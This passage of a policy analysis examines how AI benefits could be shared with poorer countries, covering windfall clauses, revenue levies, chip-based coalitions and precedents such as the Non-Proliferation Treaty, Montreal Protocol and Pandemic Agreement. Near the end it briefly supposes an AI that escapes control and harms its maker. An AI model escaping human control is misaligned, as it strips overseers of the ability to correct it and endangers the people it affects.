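**Technology and skills.** At an Oxford workshop on sharing AI's benefits, experts suggested patent pools, in which owners license important techniques together on easy terms. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes public datasets and models in many languages, and cites a Nigerian open-source language model as an example. Training people is harder to turn into a lasting benefit because they can move abroad. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in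 2022, so a poorer country that pays for training may be subsidising richer ones.

Givers and recipients conflict least over basic infrastructure. A country that receives fibre-optic cables and power lines keeps them whatever happens to the agreement, and neither can be used as a weapon. Narrow AI tools for medicine and farming are also fairly safe. *Options and Motivations* recommends starting with both infrastructure and these tools immediately, without waiting for a treaty.

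### Money and the windfall clause

Cash is the most flexible form of help, since the receiving government can spend it on AI or on something more urgent. Leading states could tax AI companies and use the revenue to increase foreign aid. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests setting up AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people in poorer countries, so the payments would rise with the companies' profits.

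The windfall clause relies on the companies. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI developers promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The rate depends on how a company's profits compare with the output of the whole world economy:

| Part of a company's profits, as a share of world output | Share of that part it donates |
|---|---|
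| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives away nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits.

The promise costs little when such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning them by 2060, and estimate the promise's cost in 2019 at $649 million. (A discount rate of exactly 10% gives a figure closer to $1 billion.) Their argument that companies can legally make the promise rests partly on this low cost, because American company directors have to act in the company's interest but have wide discretion over donations. The argument gets harder to make as the windfall becomes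 more likely, since the same promise would cost fifty times as much at a 50% chance.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall, but a clause needs only a company's consent, and the money can go abroad more easily than tax revenue. They also worry that companies would evade the clause through loopholes or accounting tricks. OpenAI's history gives another reason for doubt. It originally capped investors' returns and promised the excess to a nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment.

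*Predistribution over Redistribution* argues for giving many people a chance to benefit from AI early on, which would make extreme concentration less likely. A windfall clause, by contrast, takes effect only once a company is already enormously rich. In a world economy of $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit.

### A levy on AI revenue

Sharing a percentage of revenue would provide money immediately. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The table divides a share of that among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. The countries the World Bank classifies as low-income have a broadly similar total population, though many of the very poor live elsewhere.

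| Source of money | Total per year | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of Anthropic's revenue | $0.81 billion | $1.16 |
| 10% of Anthropic's revenue | $8.1 billion | $11.57 |
| Aid from the main donor countries in 2025 | $174.3 billion | $249 |
| Aid if those donors met the UN target | $469 billion | $670 |

The aid figure, from the OECD (2026), overstates what the very poor receive because it includes aid to middle-income countries and the cost of hosting refugees within donor countries. The revenue figure is an annual rate based on recent sales. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) gives actual revenue for three months. At an annual rate, that revenue would make the 1% levy worth 96 cents per person.

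Even a 10% levy on Anthropic would be small next to recent cuts in aid. Aid fell by 23.1% in 2025 after inflation, or about $52 billion. IISD's *ODA in historic decline* reports that the OECD expects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026, or about another $10 billion. Even if the whole AI industry earned five times as much as Anthropic, a 1% levy would raise less than $6 per person.

A 1% levy on AI revenue would match present aid only if that revenue reached about $17 trillion a year. Promises of a percentage therefore cost little now but could become very valuable if AI transforms the economy, so poorer countries have a reason to seek them early. But donors' record gives little reason to rely on such promises. The longstanding UN target is for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. In 2025 they gave 0.26%, leaving a shortfall of about $295 billion, more than three and a half times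 Anthropic's annual revenue.

### Benefits in return for safety rules

A leading state has a stronger reason to keep paying if it gets something in return. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) applies this to an American-led coalition. The states that gain most from AI would help pay for benefits to the others, and every member would follow common safety rules. The United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could enforce the rules by expelling a country that broke them and cutting off its chip supply.

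The rules would cover only AI capable of causing a catastrophe, so most AI work in poorer countries could continue as before. Recipient countries could choose among cheaper access to models, help adapting them, computing power to run them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to help design the programme from the start, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

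The main danger is that a country takes the benefits and leaves. Suppose membership is worth $100 million a year to a country, and a developer that wants to escape the rules offers it $300 million for a site. At a discount rate of 10%, the future benefits it would lose by accepting are worth $1 billion today, so it is better off refusing. But if it had received the $1 billion in advance, in chips it could keep, it could accept the offer and lose nothing.

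If benefits are provided annually, the coalition can withhold them from a country that breaks the rules, but the recipient risks losing them suddenly or unfairly. A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring a long notice period before benefits end, or by letting an independent panel decide whether a country has broken the rules. It could also combine permanent gifts, such as power lines, with access to cloud computing that members would lose if they cheated. None of these measures would protect recipients if the leading states stopped providing benefits because they no longer needed the recipients' cooperation.

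Conditions can also be unfair from the start. *Options and Motivations* describes how a leading state could restrict a technology that recipients would otherwise have gained through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions.

### What poorer countries can bargain with

Poorer countries have most of the votes in the UN, so they can give or deny a treaty the appearance of worldwide consent. That matters to governments that want support for their own version of the rules. But leading states have often written rules without them. A UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven recent international AI initiatives. The United States and China could also sign a pact without a vote by other countries.

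Minerals give a few countries some leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, mines most of the world's cobalt, which manufacturers use in batteries. But refusing to sell would hurt the seller too, and buyers could use stockpiles or look for substitutes. A mining country has more leverage if it also refines the ore. Much of China's leverage over minerals comes from its refineries.

Land and electricity are useful to companies that can't get enough power at home, but many poorer countries have no spare electricity to offer. A host government gains bargaining power once a company has built a data centre, because the company can't move the building. But the company may still be able to switch off the chips from abroad. Wealthier hosts also have to accept limits. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States help build data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards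 to stop Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from overtaking the United States in compute.

A large market may be a poorer country's best legal source of leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that India was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, and suggest the country could demand access to frontier models and help building its own models. A small, poor country can't do this alone. Several such countries could negotiate together, though India might use its strength to get a better deal for itself.

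Poorer countries' last source of leverage is that they can host developers who want to escape the rules. Suppose 100 countries are outside an agreement, and each has an independent 1% chance of hosting a forbidden project. The chance that at least one does is 63%. If one country joins, that chance falls by less than half a percentage point, so the leading states have little reason to pay it much. If all 100 join, the chance falls to zero. The countries can therefore get more by bargaining together than the sum of what each could get alone.

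This leverage will grow if better algorithms allow dangerous work on fewer chips, since more countries could then host it. But threatening to host such work could backfire, because the leading states might respond with sanctions or an attack instead of money. Paying countries that make this threat would also reward them for being dangerous.

### Would a slowdown hurt the poorest most?

People who lack medicine and income have the most to gain from better technology, so delaying AI could be especially harmful to them. The UN projected that 590 million people will still live in extreme poverty in 2030, only 16% fewer than at the time of the projection. *Options and Motivations* warns that moving resources away from leading developers could delay the advances that poorer countries need.

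Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts and how much danger it removes. Suppose AI would benefit someone for the next 50 years. A race carries a 20% chance of a disaster that would end those benefits, while a deal cuts the chance to 5% but delays their start by five years. The person would get, on average, 40 years of benefits with a race and about 43 with a deal. The deal is better if the delay is shorter than about eight years.

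The choice between a race and a deal looks very different to someone who is seriously ill. A person with ten years to live can expect eight years of AI's benefits with a race and fewer than five with a deal. But this calculation counts a disaster only as the loss of those benefits. The case for a deal is stronger if the disaster would also kill people.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that an agreement to stop further AI development could include sharing the benefits of current systems. For many people, the delay in benefiting from an invention comes from waiting for it to reach them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of obstetric forceps, which a family of London surgeons invented in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than three generations. After a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723, forceps became standard practice within a decade, first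 in Europe and then more widely.

Suppose a new medicine would arrive in 2030 without a slowdown and take 15 years to reach poor patients. If a slowdown postponed the discovery to 2035 but the agreement cut the wait to five years, those patients would get the medicine in 2040 instead of 2045. This is a good argument for including benefit sharing in any slowdown, but it doesn't justify slowing down, because governments could cut the wait to five years without postponing the discovery, and poor patients would then get the medicine in 2035.

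### Would the benefits create dependence?

A country that receives AI services but has no say in the rules could end up weaker. Its government might dismiss staff or stop developing its own systems because it expects a foreign model to do the work. If the supplier withdraws the model, or threatens to, the country has no replacement. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has drawn similar complaints about unequal treatment.

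Access can also change for reasons unrelated to the recipient. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted all countries into three groups for access to advanced chips. By May 2025, before the rule had taken effect, the Trump administration was planning to repeal it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A government that had planned its data centres around the rule would have had to redo those plans after four months.

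The usual proposal is to give poorer countries a vote. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) calls for a funded seat for them in global AI governance. Funding matters because a small ministry may have no AI specialist to send to the talks. But a vote does little to protect a country if its AI supplier can ignore the result. A right to continued service that an outside body could enforce, or a choice of suppliers, would protect it better.

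The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a choice between relying on foreign AI, at the risk of coercion, and refusing it and falling behind. It argues that mid-sized economies could avoid this choice by pooling their computing power, data and talent to build competitive models. Poorer countries could perhaps join them, but they would have less to contribute and might come to depend on the project's larger members instead. A realistic aim for most of them is to be able to switch suppliers. To make that possible, they could keep their data at home, train local engineers and maintain an open-weight model as a backup, even if it was less capable.

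### Would the two powers form a cartel?

A pact between the United States and China could resemble a cartel, a group of suppliers that agree to limit what they sell, usually to keep prices high. The two countries would limit the most capable AI, perhaps ban new open-weight models, and stop anyone else from catching up. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that both countries back a single leading laboratory. Other countries might then have only one place to buy the best AI.

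Ending the race would also take away leverage that poorer countries have now. The United States and China both offer AI to win allies and customers, so a government can use one's offer to seek better terms from the other. If the rivals became partners, they would have less geopolitical reason to share. A grand bargain would have to include a binding promise to share, or poorer countries could receive less from a successful deal than from continued competition.

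One answer is that power over AI is already concentrated. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* points out that a small number of people in a few companies are making decisions that could affect everyone. An agreement between governments could make those people more accountable. But the flaws of the present arrangement don't show that a pact would be better, since it might just add the force of two governments to the companies' existing power.

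The strength of the cartel objection depends on the pact's terms. Limits on nuclear warheads also restrict supply, but few people object to them as cartels. The comparison holds if a pact limits only AI that is dangerous to everyone and lets companies compete over the rest. Hausenloy's proposal does this by banning superintelligence and leaving commercial AI alone. Plan A would restrict much more, although its scenario includes about ten companies with enough compute to compete.

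The treaty could also guarantee access at a fair price, let any country join on published terms, and require the two powers to justify each restriction to an outside body. These conditions would make it harder for the two powers to use safety as an excuse to hold other countries back, but would also remove some of the advantage that might persuade them to sign.

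## What earlier bargains delivered

Governments have traded restraint for shared benefits before. In the best-known case, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the nuclear powers promised to help them with peaceful nuclear technology and to work towards disarmament. Governments later attempted similar exchanges over chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, minerals on the ocean floor, and vaccines in a pandemic. Rich countries kept some of their promises and rewrote others before any payment was due.

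### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would also spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Once it was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

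Baruch built on the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which American officials and scientists had written that March. They concluded that reactors and bombs need the same industry and technology, as Miller (2017) recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Inspectors watching a national programme might therefore see nothing clearly forbidden until very late, so the report proposed that an international body do the dangerous work. It also proposed spreading the plants across several countries, so that if a state seized those on its soil, its rivals would have some too. Plan A applies a harsher version of the same idea to its data centres in Mongolia and Canada.

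The two sides disagreed about who should go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would accept international control of its nuclear work while the Americans still had bombs. The plan also barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment of a violator. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first, destroying all existing ones within three months, and setting up controls afterward. The United States would then have disarmed before it could check on the Soviet Union. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan got no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

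So neither side gave up or shared anything. Each proposal had a commitment problem because it required one side to trust the other through the most dangerous stage. A better timetable might not have helped, since Stalin had already ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945.

Rufo Guerreschi leads a coalition that wants the United States and China to revive the 1946 Baruch Plan for AI. That should be easier in one respect, because both countries have advanced AI and could stop at the same time, whereas in 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs to dismantle.

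### Atoms for Peace

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology without international ownership. In a speech to the UN in December 1953, he suggested that the nuclear powers donate uranium from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would pass it on for use in farming, medicine and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012) says the agency's purpose was to reduce the incentives to pursue nuclear weapons.

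The IAEA both helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they don't divert it to weapons. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, points out that it isn't clear which task should take priority, and that the conflict sometimes slows the adoption of better inspection tools. A body that hands out compute and polices its use would have the same difficulty.

Eisenhower's pool of donated fuel never became important. Countries got most of their reactors, fuel and training directly from supplier states, which chose their own customers. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to explain those choices. Suppliers used nuclear aid to strengthen their allies and to court the enemies of their enemies, and democratic suppliers also favoured other democracies. Fuhrmann found very little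 evidence that suppliers chose whom to help out of a wish to prevent the spread of weapons.

Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* adds access to oil as a motive for nuclear aid. Its cases include American aid to Iran from 1957 to 1979, Soviet aid to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq. All three recipients later became a concern for the countries that had helped them or for those countries' allies.

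India is the clearest case of diversion. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. Both asked India to promise peaceful use, but neither had the right to inspect the reactor. India used plutonium made there in a 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion.

### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made sharing nuclear technology part of an explicit trade. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Under Article VI, every member must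 negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty holds non-nuclear states to stricter terms than the nuclear powers. Non-nuclear states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons from the day they join, and inspectors check that they comply. Article VI requires the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but it sets no deadline, and no one inspects whether they do.

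**What the states without weapons delivered.** The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, according to MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later left. The treaty doesn't fully explain the low number, because many members never wanted a bomb, and others, such as Japan and West Germany, relied on American protection.

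**What the nuclear powers delivered.** The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Most of that fall came from the end of the Cold War and from treaties between Washington and Moscow. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026, and China has been adding warheads. No nuclear power has set a date for giving up its arsenal.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, which gave states without nuclear weapons a way to press the nuclear powers for more concessions. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, and in return the nuclear powers promised, among other things, to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished a test-ban treaty that year, but the United States and China have never ratified it, and it still isn't in force. States without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let the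 Non-Proliferation Treaty expire. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear powers has joined it.

**Peaceful technology.** American officials point to this part of the bargain as a success. Ford (2018), in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, told an IAEA conference that it was a benefit of the treaty system for the developing world. American voluntary contributions to peaceful nuclear projects came to more than $374 million between 2010 and late 2018, or a little over $40 million a year. The money supports useful work in cancer treatment and farming, but it doesn't build power stations. No country in the World Bank's low-income group runs a commercial nuclear power reactor, and a right to the technology is worth little to a government that can't afford a reactor or has no grid to connect it to.

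Members also complain that India got the treaty's benefits without joining it. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted India from their rule against selling it to states that don't accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. The United States had pushed for the exemption because it wanted a closer partnership with India. The exemption weakened one of the main rewards for giving up the bomb.

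### Did nuclear aid spread weapons?

A state may agree to give up weapons in exchange for technology, but it can also learn from that technology how to make them. Researchers have tried to find out which effect is stronger.

Using the data on more than 2,000 agreements, Fuhrmann (2009) found in *Spreading Temptation* that countries that received civil nuclear aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann concluded that no such aid is "proliferation-proof".

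Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). Miller cites their finding that states which received technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel, both of which can also produce material for a bomb. The finding is a reason for caution about the most sensitive kind of aid, but it doesn't show that radiotherapy equipment is dangerous.

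Miller reaches a different conclusion about nuclear power stations. From 1945 to 2009, 28 states had a power reactor in operation or under construction and never pursued weapons. Several of them, such as Finland, Japan and Ukraine, are in dangerous regions. Miller also compares countries' yearly chance of starting a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000. The number of programmes in the table is derived from the percentages.

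| Country's situation in a given year | Observations | Weapons programmes begun | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with an operating reactor appear slightly less likely to seek the bomb than the rest. If reactors under construction count too, countries with reactors appear two and a half times as likely to seek it, though that difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The comparison depends on 15 decisions to seek the bomb. If one of the four in the third row belonged in the fourth, the gap would shrink to 0.38% against 0.22%.

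Rich, industrialised countries are more likely to have reactors and more able to build bombs, so most of Miller's nine statistical models adjusted for such differences. Nuclear energy was associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of the nine, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of them. Miller acknowledges that any effect is hard to detect because weapons programmes are so rare. The study supports the view that power stations haven't been a major cause of weapons programmes, but it can't rule out a modest effect.

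Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right because they count different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, including those for research reactors and training, while Miller counts only power reactors that a country has built or begun to build. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor, including Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all sought nuclear weapons. Some governments may have wanted the aid because they already wanted a bomb. If so, part of the link between aid and weapons would reflect which governments asked for help, and withholding it might have slowed those governments without changing their minds.

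Miller suggests that a large nuclear energy programme could restrain a government because it depends on foreign fuel and parts for decades, so sanctions would hurt more, and because its dealings with foreign companies give intelligence agencies more to watch. South Korea, for example, started seeking a bomb before it began building nuclear power stations, but in the 1970s it dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after Washington threatened its reactor financing and its alliance with the United States. Losing the alliance was probably the greater threat.

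The United States did not require customers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection until 1978, after India's test, and the other main suppliers followed in 1992. Atoms for Peace therefore ran for 25 years before its largest supplier imposed the condition that would have made it a bargain. For AI, the nearest equivalent of foreign fuel is cloud computing, which a supplier can cut off, while nuclear training and research reactors are more like skills and open-weight models.

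Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often have seriously hampered weapons work in developing countries. Weapons projects that began before 1970 all succeeded, after about seven years on average, but only three of the ten that began later did, and they took about 17 years. But the most capable countries had mostly built their bombs by 1970, so the later projects would probably have struggled even without the treaty.

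### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to cut production and consumption first, while developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years to comply. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

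China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. Both expected their people to buy enormous numbers of refrigerators, and neither wanted to pay extra to solve an ozone problem that richer countries had caused.

In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the added cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment to use a safer coolant, but would have spent $1 million replacing old machines anyway. The fund would pay the other $2 million. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, plus $80 million if China and India, which had held out, joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

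Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into the fund since then. They pledged $965 million for 2024 to 2026, or about $320 million a year. A 1% levy on Anthropic's current revenue would raise more than twice that annual amount. Developing countries hold half of the 14 seats on the committee that spends the money, and any vote needs a majority of each half to pass. Poorer countries therefore have a veto over how the fund works, which none of the AI drafts offers them.

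Every UN member state has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

There was some cheating. Russia missed its 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, and donors outside the fund paid to close its factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell again. It took years to find the source, even though anyone with the right instrument can measure CFCs in the air.

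The fund contributed to this success but was not the main reason for it. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if it acted alone. Restraint left the country better off whatever others did, so it faced neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt of the race models. Substitutes were also being developed, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to sell them. The fund solved the remaining problem, which was that poorer countries could have undone the benefits by building their own CFC factories.

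A leading AI state would be in that position only if it thought the danger was so great that it would stop whatever its rival did. It would then have a selfish reason to pay poorer countries to stop too. Roussel and colleagues' model includes such a case, but only when a catastrophe is several times as bad as victory is good.

### Minerals on the ocean floor

Lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt and manganese cover parts of the deep seabed. In the 1970s many people expected a mining boom there, and developing countries feared that a few rich countries would take everything. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national borders "the common heritage of mankind" and set up an authority to govern it.

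The sharing terms were ambitious. A mining company would have to survey enough seabed for two mines, and the authority would reserve one site for developing countries or for its own international mining company, the Enterprise. Rich countries would help finance the Enterprise's first mine. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it couldn't buy what it needed elsewhere. The convention also limited seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

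The United States voted against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign it. By 1993 enough countries had ratified it for it to take effect the following year, but almost all of them were developing countries. Hardly any of the states with the money and machinery to mine the seabed would be part of its common-heritage regime.

They gave way in July 1994, in an agreement that cancelled the compulsory technology transfer, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise. The Enterprise would now have to work through joint ventures, and the largest economies gained more control over the authority's decisions. Germany joined the convention in 1994, Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997. The United States, whose objections had shaped many of the changes, signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified it or joined the convention.

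By 2025 no company had begun commercial mining under the convention, so there were no royalties to divide. Nauru and Tonga sponsor exploration of reserved sites, though not quite in the way the designers imagined, because the subsidiaries doing it belong to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, which supplies the money and technology. In April 2025 President Trump ordered faster permits for seabed mining under American law, and The Metals Company applied for one within days, bypassing the authority.

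This history weakens the case for seeking a percentage of AI's gains while such promises are still easy to make. Developing countries secured such a promise for seabed mining, but rich states rewrote the terms 12 years later, before anyone had paid anything. The poorer countries couldn't hold them to the original deal because they couldn't mine without the rich states.

Unlike seabed mining, AI already earns large sums, so payments under a sharing agreement could start at once. But seabed minerals lie outside every country's territory, which gave the claim of common ownership some legal basis. AI companies own their models and data centres, so their governments would have to take the gains from them.

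### The Pandemic Agreement

During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought up most of the early vaccines. Poorer countries wanted firmer guarantees for the next pandemic. In return, they could offer samples and genetic sequences of new viruses found within their borders, which vaccine makers need. Indonesia had used this leverage in 2007, when it stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. In 2011, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed on a system for influenza in which manufacturers contribute money and vaccines.

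The Pandemic Agreement would extend that exchange to other dangerous pathogens. WHO's members approved it in committee in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and adopted it by consensus the next day, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part.

Manufacturers that join the system would offer WHO rapid access to a targeted 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests as they make them, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reports that half of that would be allocated to WHO and the other half offered at "affordable prices". Think Global Health's *Negotiators Finalize Terms of Pandemic Agreement* calls the 20% share a central demand of the African countries. The share is still modest, since the countries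 the World Bank classes as low- and middle-income, excluding China, have roughly two-thirds of the world's people.

The agreement is much weaker on technology. Poorer countries wanted to make their own vaccines, but countries with large drug industries feared that compulsory transfers would discourage research. Under Article 11, governments are to promote the transfer of technology "as mutually agreed", so a company can refuse ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Third World Resurgence objects that, outside the pathogen system, the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments.

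The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. Negotiators haven't finished the annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which is meant to contain the details of the exchange. Countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

The main dispute is about when a manufacturer becomes bound to share. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two proposals. African countries want the country that finds a pathogen to keep control of the samples and raw data, which a company could see only after accepting binding terms. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases and offer several routes of access. Both proposals include binding contracts, but the EU and other industrialised countries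 warn that heavy obligations from the first stage of research would slow science and burden small companies, and might lead users to avoid the system.

More than 80 states submitted their own draft contracts in December 2025. By September 2026 nearly every regional group that spoke at the talks wanted standard contracts, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need for Binding Contracts with Pharma*. The EU's chief negotiator had criticised this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia's delegate answered that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

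Some participants in the talks argue that manufacturers could get a pathogen's genetic sequence without the system. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns to Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes Pakistan's reply that availability somewhere isn't the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". That reply is reasonable when a company needs samples and legal certainty. But a sequence can spread worldwide in seconds, and the country that found the virus then has much less to bargain with.

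In May 2026 the negotiators got another year. After the November round, their co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). They now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). So far the poorer countries have received nothing under the agreement and have taken on no duty to share pathogens.

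### Where the comparisons with AI fail

AI differs from each of these technologies in ways that affect what a bargain could achieve.

| | Who controls it | What people can copy | Commercial value of what a deal limits or shares | Pace of change | Danger to its owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Governments | Designs, but not uranium or plutonium | Almost none for weapons | Decades | Accidents and retaliation |
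| CFCs | Chemical companies | Recipes, but not factories | Modest, with substitutes coming | Years | Damage to health and crops everywhere |
| Seabed minerals | An international authority and mining companies | Little | Uncertain | Decades | Little |
| Pathogens and vaccines | Governments and drug companies | Genetic sequences, but not doses | High in a pandemic | Weeks in an outbreak | Infection |
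| Frontier AI | Mostly companies | Trained models and methods, but not chips | Very high | Months | Loss of control |

Under an AI bargain, Washington would have to restrain private companies that have lawyers, shareholders and allies in Congress, whereas the American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear weapons and could order them dismantled. The Pandemic Agreement is the closest parallel because governments are promising vaccines that companies make, and the terms of those companies' contracts have delayed the agreement.

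Nuclear inspectors count material. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* gives the quantities the IAEA uses as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form or eight kilograms of plutonium. Stealing plutonium shrinks the stock, but someone who copies a trained model leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft. Chips are more like plutonium, but they also do harmless work, so counting them isn't enough.

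The Non-Proliferation Treaty took no product away from consumers, because nuclear weapons were never sold to the public. CFCs were sold commercially, but buyers soon had substitutes that were almost as good. The most capable general-purpose AI has no substitute, though narrow tools for medicine or farming could replace some of its uses. Limiting frontier AI would therefore cost the leading states more than any of these treaties did, but their profits from AI would also make it easier for them to pay for a fund.

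**Speed.** Talks on the Pandemic Agreement began in December 2021, nearly a year before the release of ChatGPT, and will last more than five years even if they finish on time. An AI treaty would need a way to change its limits quickly. One model is the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten existing controls by a vote that binds them all, without a new round of ratifications. MIRI proposes an agency whose head could change some limits immediately, for up to 30 days.

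An AI that escaped control could harm its maker first, whereas a nuclear arsenal threatens its owner mainly through accidents and the enemy's reply. That makes restraint more attractive to the major AI powers than it was to the nuclear powers, provided their leaders believe in the danger. If they do, the ozone treaty is the better guide to how they will treat poorer countries, since rich states paid those countries to stop making chemicals that harmed everyone. If they don't, they are likely to act as rich states did in the seabed talks, staying out of the agreement until the terms suited them.

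### What the famous cases leave out

People who propose AI treaties usually look for precedents among agreements they have heard of, and successful agreements are more likely to become well known. Suppose governments attempt 40 bargains and ten succeed. If eight of the ten successes become well known but only three of the 30 failures do, someone who studies only the well-known cases will find a success rate of 73% (eight of 11), although the true rate is 25%.

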